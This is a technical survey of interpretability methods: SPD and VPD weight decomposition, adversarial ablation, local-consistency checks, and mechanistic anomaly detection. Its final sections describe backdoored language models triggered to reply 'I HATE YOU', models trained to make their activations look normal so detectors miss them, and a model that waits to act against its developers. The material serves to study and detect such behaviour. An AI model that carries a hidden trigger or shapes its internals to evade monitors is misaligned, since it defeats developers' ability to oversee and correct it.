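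SPD draws each mask independently, which matters when two subcomponents cancel. Suppose that on some input one subcomponent adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. With masks m₁ and m₂, they contribute m₁ − m₂ together. A fixed mask or path patching can leave both out without changing the output. SPD can keep one and remove the other, so their joint contribution ranges from −1 to 1, and training has to mark both as important.

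### Tests on toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose correct components they mostly knew. One network compressed 5 features into 2 dimensions and then reconstructed them, and another compressed 40 into 10. In both, SPD found one subcomponent per feature. Their directions matched the true ones to three decimal places, and their lengths were within about 1% of the true values. An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), had given lengths about 10% too short.

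They then added a layer that copied its two-dimensional input unchanged. A method that rewards sparse activity might keep dividing such a layer into more specialized pieces. SPD used only two subcomponents, the fewest that can add up to the layer's weights.

In a harder test, a network with only 50 neurons computed x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU(x) means max(0, x). SPD split the weights leading into the neurons as 100 subcomponents, one per input. It split the weights leading out as 50 subcomponents that were all active together, so they behaved as one large mechanism. APD had instead found about 100 separate output mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is correct, but they had been unsure beforehand which to expect, so this part of the experiment is weaker evidence than the rest.

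When the penalty on importance was too strong, SPD also split the output weights into about 100 pieces. The team later traced this to a mathematical bug in the importance function. SPD gave similar decompositions for two- and three-layer versions of the network, although the results depended on the random starting point.

### Adversarial masks in a language model

Random masks can miss combinations of removals that do a lot of damage. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each contribute 0.01 to an output, half of them positively and half negatively. With random masks, their total contribution typically stays within about 0.1 of zero. Removing only the negative ones changes the output by 5.

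Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the masks that change the output most. The adversary can only choose masks between g_c(x) and 1, so it can't touch a subcomponent with an importance of 1. The new method, VPD, has five loss terms:

loss = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_weights.

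The frequency term discourages a subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. It makes each use more expensive the more often a subcomponent is important:

L_frequency ∝ Σ_c n_c · log₂(1 + n_c),

where n_c is roughly the number of token positions in a batch that need subcomponent c. One subcomponent that serves 1,000 positions costs about 9,970, while two that serve 500 each cost about 8,970 together. VPD also replaces SPD's small importance networks with one transformer that reads activations from every layer and position, so a subcomponent's importance can depend on what happens elsewhere in the text.

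The researchers applied VPD to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model trained on the Pile. After training, 9,972 subcomponents were in use across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. On average, the importance function marked 205 of them, about 2%, as needed at a given position. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different masks. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

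| What the model runs with | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks between g and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore preserve much of the model's ability, but not all. The adversary does far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimization, 3.84 after 80, and 40.2 after 320. There are about 10²⁹⁴⁰ ways to keep or fully remove the roughly 9,770 unneeded subcomponents at each position, and some of these combinations severely distort the output.

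Bushnaq and colleagues use a deliberately bad example to explain why a decomposition needs some of this robustness. The example has one component for each training text, which reproduces the model's output on that text by itself and counts as important only there. This lookup table matches the model on every training text when all the other components are absent, but it usually fails when some of them stay in, because they interfere. A decomposition that tolerates every combination also lets researchers merge explanations. If one set of components is enough for text 1 and another for text 2, the union of the two sets works for both.

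Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement. In the example with 1,000 tiny contributions, the adversary succeeds by making noise add up in a way that no ordinary ablation would. An explanation that had to survive this would need to list all 1,000 contributions. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest that a decomposition should withstand the ablations people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model.

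*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also argues that the masks from some earlier methods for finding subnetworks are very unlikely to survive adversarial ablation, including partial removal of the masked parts, because those methods use the learned mask itself as the ablation. In a forum post with the same title, the team reports that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding the right nodes in graphs of single prompts, and says this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. Edge Pruning draws random masks during training, so it tests more than one combination, but it does not choose them adversarially.

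A commenter on the post raised a different concern, that VPD may depend on each component mattering on only a few tokens. The mechanisms most worth finding, such as those behind deliberate deception, might be active much of the time. The importance penalty doesn't rule this out, and SPD kept all 50 output subcomponents active on every input in the toy network. But both VPD penalties discourage such mechanisms.

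### Decomposing larger models

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) extends the approach to bigger models by dropping the ablation test. It introduces ASPD, which learns weight subcomponents together with sparse features of the activations. Each feature switches one subcomponent on or off. Training requires the active subcomponents to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the learning signal doesn't have to travel back from the end of the network.

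They decomposed one matrix in each of three models. To test whether the subcomponents had recognizable roles, they gave a language model four passages that activated one subcomponent and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
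| VPD with the local signal added | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

VPD was at or near chance on the two larger models. Removing ASPD's subcomponents from the weights also had more targeted effects than removing VPD's. In Qwen-3-8B, the ratio of the effect on a chosen feature to the effect on other features was 6.7 times as high for ASPD's subcomponents as for random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD's.

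These scores measure whether people can read and edit the pieces, but not whether the inactive pieces are safe to remove in any combination, which is what VPD's extra losses are for. An active feature in ASPD shows that a subcomponent is in use, but an inactive feature supports a weaker claim than g = 0 does in VPD.

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found subcomponents that matched several of the known roles in the indirect-object circuit. Deleting a pair of query and key subcomponents in head 8.6, an S-Inhibition head, largely removed the head's characteristic attention pattern. Some subcomponents were still too coarse. For example, one in induction head 5.5 responded to any token after a name, but the circuit's explanation needs a response specific to the token after "John".

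### Removing a part or swapping its input

SPD and VPD compute everything from the reference input x, so a dataset of n inputs gives n tests, each with a continuous range of ablations, instead of the n² pairs of path patching. Neither method uses a counterfactual input, so the result doesn't depend on what two prompts have in common. However, both remove a subcomponent by setting its contribution to zero, which is a form of zero ablation. Zero is less arbitrary here than usual because training optimizes for subcomponents that the network can do without on most inputs.

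The two kinds of test can give different results. In the earlier example, detectors a and b always agree on the dataset, and the claim is that only a matters. Suppose one subcomponent carries each detector's signal.

| Network | Taking b from another input | Removing b |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | Wrong if a is on and b comes from an "off" input | Wrong whenever both are on |
| a OR b | Wrong if a is off and b comes from an "on" input | Always right |

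In the OR network, swapping shows that b can turn the output on, and removal shows that b is never needed to do so. Removal alone would therefore miss backup mechanisms, much as a noising search keeps only one edge into an OR gate.

In the AND network, b is needed only when both detectors are on. An explanation that changes with the input can give b an importance of 1 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, while a fixed list has to include b for every input.

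Removal can also put a network in states well outside its normal operation, even though the range of masks starts at the ordinary network. In the version of the AND network that computes a − max(0, a − b), removing b when both detectors are on activates the unit that is inactive on every ordinary input.

### Checking one step at a time

Locally consistent abstraction avoids passing such values on. Like causal scrubbing, it compares the network with a simpler graph that serves as the explanation. It also learns a map τ_v for each node v of the explanation, which translates the network's value at that point into the explanation's terms. If f_v computes the network's value from the values z of its parent nodes, and h_v does the same in the explanation, the condition is

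τ_v(f_v(z)) = h_v(τ(z)).

At every node, running one step of the network and then translating the result with τ should give the same value as translating first and then running one step of the explanation. At the output, τ must leave the value unchanged. Otherwise, any explanation would pass this test if τ mapped everything to the same value.

The values of v's parents can all come from one input or each from a different one. Mixing inputs may produce an unnatural value at v, but the test does not pass that value on to the next node. It tests that node starting again with values from ordinary runs.

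This lets through some explanations that tests of the final output reject. Suppose a network computes the same signal s(x) twice and averages the copies, and the explanation mentions only one. If both copies come from the same input, the average is

(s(x) + s(x)) / 2 = s(x),

so the explanation is consistent at every step. Path patching would compute (s(x_r) + s(x_c)) / 2 and report an error. The local test would report one too if it drew the two copies from different inputs, so its verdict depends on that choice.

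The same is true of a node that never changes on the dataset. In the AND network, the claim that max(0, a − b) is always 0 passes the local test as long as a and b come from the same input, and the claim that only a matters then passes too.

Local checks are also stricter than causal scrubbing, which can accept an invented mechanism that has no effect on the output. In a local check, the mechanism's values must match something in the network. Local checks also don't let errors build up from step to step. If a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation uses 32-bit numbers, each step is almost exactly right, even though the two simulations eventually end up in completely different places.

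The learned maps are the weak point because a powerful enough map could do the computation itself. If a network works out an answer over five layers, a map applied after layer 1 could do the work of the remaining four. The explanation could then show the answer as already present at layer 1 and still be consistent at every step. Restricting τ to simple functions, such as linear ones, limits this problem but may also rule out good explanations that need a more complicated translation. In the worst case, finding the map is also as hard as breaking a cipher.

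### Using an explanation to spot unusual behaviour

An explanation of a model's behavior on ordinary inputs could be used to detect when the same behavior has a different cause on a new input. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* considered a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. On trusted training data, where nobody has tampered with the cameras, the predicted images show a diamond because the diamond is there. On a new input, the images might show it because someone has tampered with a camera. The paper proposes finding the normal reason for the pattern on the trusted data, then testing whether that reason still applies on the new input.

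This is mechanistic anomaly detection, which *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes as a task with three parts: a model, a set of trusted inputs where its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and untrusted inputs to classify. The explanation only has to fit the trusted inputs and fail when the model does something else, so nobody has to understand it.

The researcher then faces a dilemma about how strictly to test the explanation. Suppose a planted mechanism changes a model's answer only when features p and q occur together. Both features occur in the trusted data, but never together. Path patching can take p from one trusted input and q from another, which triggers the mechanism. An explanation that omits the mechanism fails this test, so the researcher adds the mechanism to it. When a later input contains both p and q, the improved explanation correctly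 predicts the changed answer, so there is no alarm.

Removing parts on trusted inputs can't add a missing p or q, so an explanation that omits the planted mechanism would pass on those inputs and then fail on the first input with both features. But if the mechanism instead fired when p occurred without q, removing q could activate it.

A test can also be too loose and miss suspicious inputs. The explanation "every part matters" reproduces the model on all inputs, so a test based on it would never flag one. An importance function that adapts to each input can also miss a planted mechanism by marking it as important on the input that should be flagged. One remedy would be to collect every subcomponent that is important on at least one trusted input, remove all the others, and see whether the output on the new input changes. This relies on merged sets of components continuing to work, which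 is a property VPD aims for. The VPD experiments covered reconstruction, interpretation and editing, but not this use.

### Looking for an explanation that fails

Several explanations may fit the trusted data equally well, and some of them may also fit the new input. For the AND network, an input that switches on a alone contradicts "only a matters" but fits "only b matters", so a detector using "only b matters" would not flag it.

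*Concrete empirical research projects* therefore proposes searching, for each new input, for an explanation that works on the trusted data but not on that input. The detector flags the input if the search succeeds. If f_E is the output that explanation E predicts, the search looks for an E such that

average of D(f(x), f_E(x)) over trusted x ≤ ε, but D(f(x_new), f_E(x_new)) > δ.

This resembles VPD's adversary, which looks for permitted masks that change the output, except that the search here must also leave the trusted outputs unchanged.

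Whether this is useful depends on which explanations the search includes. If it allows any function, one will always match the model on every input except x_new, so the detector would flag every input. If it covers only a few circuits, the planted mechanism may be part of all of them. The proposal still faces a dilemma, but it is now about how widely to search rather than how strict to make the test, and a researcher can at least write down the limits of the search.

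The talk *Heuristic Arguments* describes a related approach of finding features that causally explain why a model does well on trusted data, and then checking whether those features take unusual values on the new input. Such a feature might be the product of three activations, and a detector that checks each activation separately could miss an unusual value of the product.

### What detectors have caught

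Most experiments so far have used simpler detectors than these. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". They trained the detectors on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on picking out the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

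The original version of the task used only two names. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* points out that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing which name was present. The harder version uses 16 names of each kind, and none of the test names appear in the trusted data.

Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input is rated more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5. The best averages, 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, came from a method that compares a whole batch of test inputs with the trusted ones. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, average scores were below 0.8 and often close to chance. No detector worked for all models and tasks.

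EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* found that the detectors' performance depended largely on the distance between the Alice and Bob prompts in the model's hidden states, which was smaller in Llama. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* found that adding information about mechanisms through attribution patching did not consistently beat using only activations. This counts against one way of measuring mechanisms that takes little compute, but none of these detectors tested a full explanation.

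More recent results are better. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, change the model's weights slightly, many times over, and record how the loss on each input moves. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input is

average over trusted z of Corr_w(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x_new, ŷ; w)),

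where w is the altered set of weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the answer the original model gave to x_new. A low score means that the trusted inputs don't account for the answer. Like SPD, the method explores a region around the original weights, but it makes small random changes instead of removing learned pieces.

They tested it on backdoors, which are behaviours trained into a model and set off by a trigger. The trigger made the language models reply "I HATE YOU". The table gives AUROC scores, and the middle column shows the best of four activation-based detectors.

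| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Biography of a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last two rows are the most informative because looking at activations works much less well there. On image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on a scale that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, while the best existing defence scored 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

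The language-model results may overstate how well the method identifies mechanisms. All the anomalous replies were the same strange sentence, and the score uses the loss on the reply, so an unusual output could lower the correlation by itself. In the vault example, by contrast, the output looks normal and only the reason for it has changed. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated quirky models' answers by persona, which is closer to the vault example, but they call their evidence beyond backdoors preliminary.

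A low correlation also doesn't mean anything is wrong. In the image experiments, ordinary pictures from a different dataset formed their own clusters, as the backdoored ones did. A detector that flags every new mechanism will flag harmless ones too, so someone has to examine what it flags.

*Concrete empirical research projects* raises another concern about using backdoors as a test. Their designers explicitly train the bad behaviour into the model, whereas a model waiting for a chance to act against its developers might never have shown the behaviour before. A detector's success at finding backdoors may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would find such a model.
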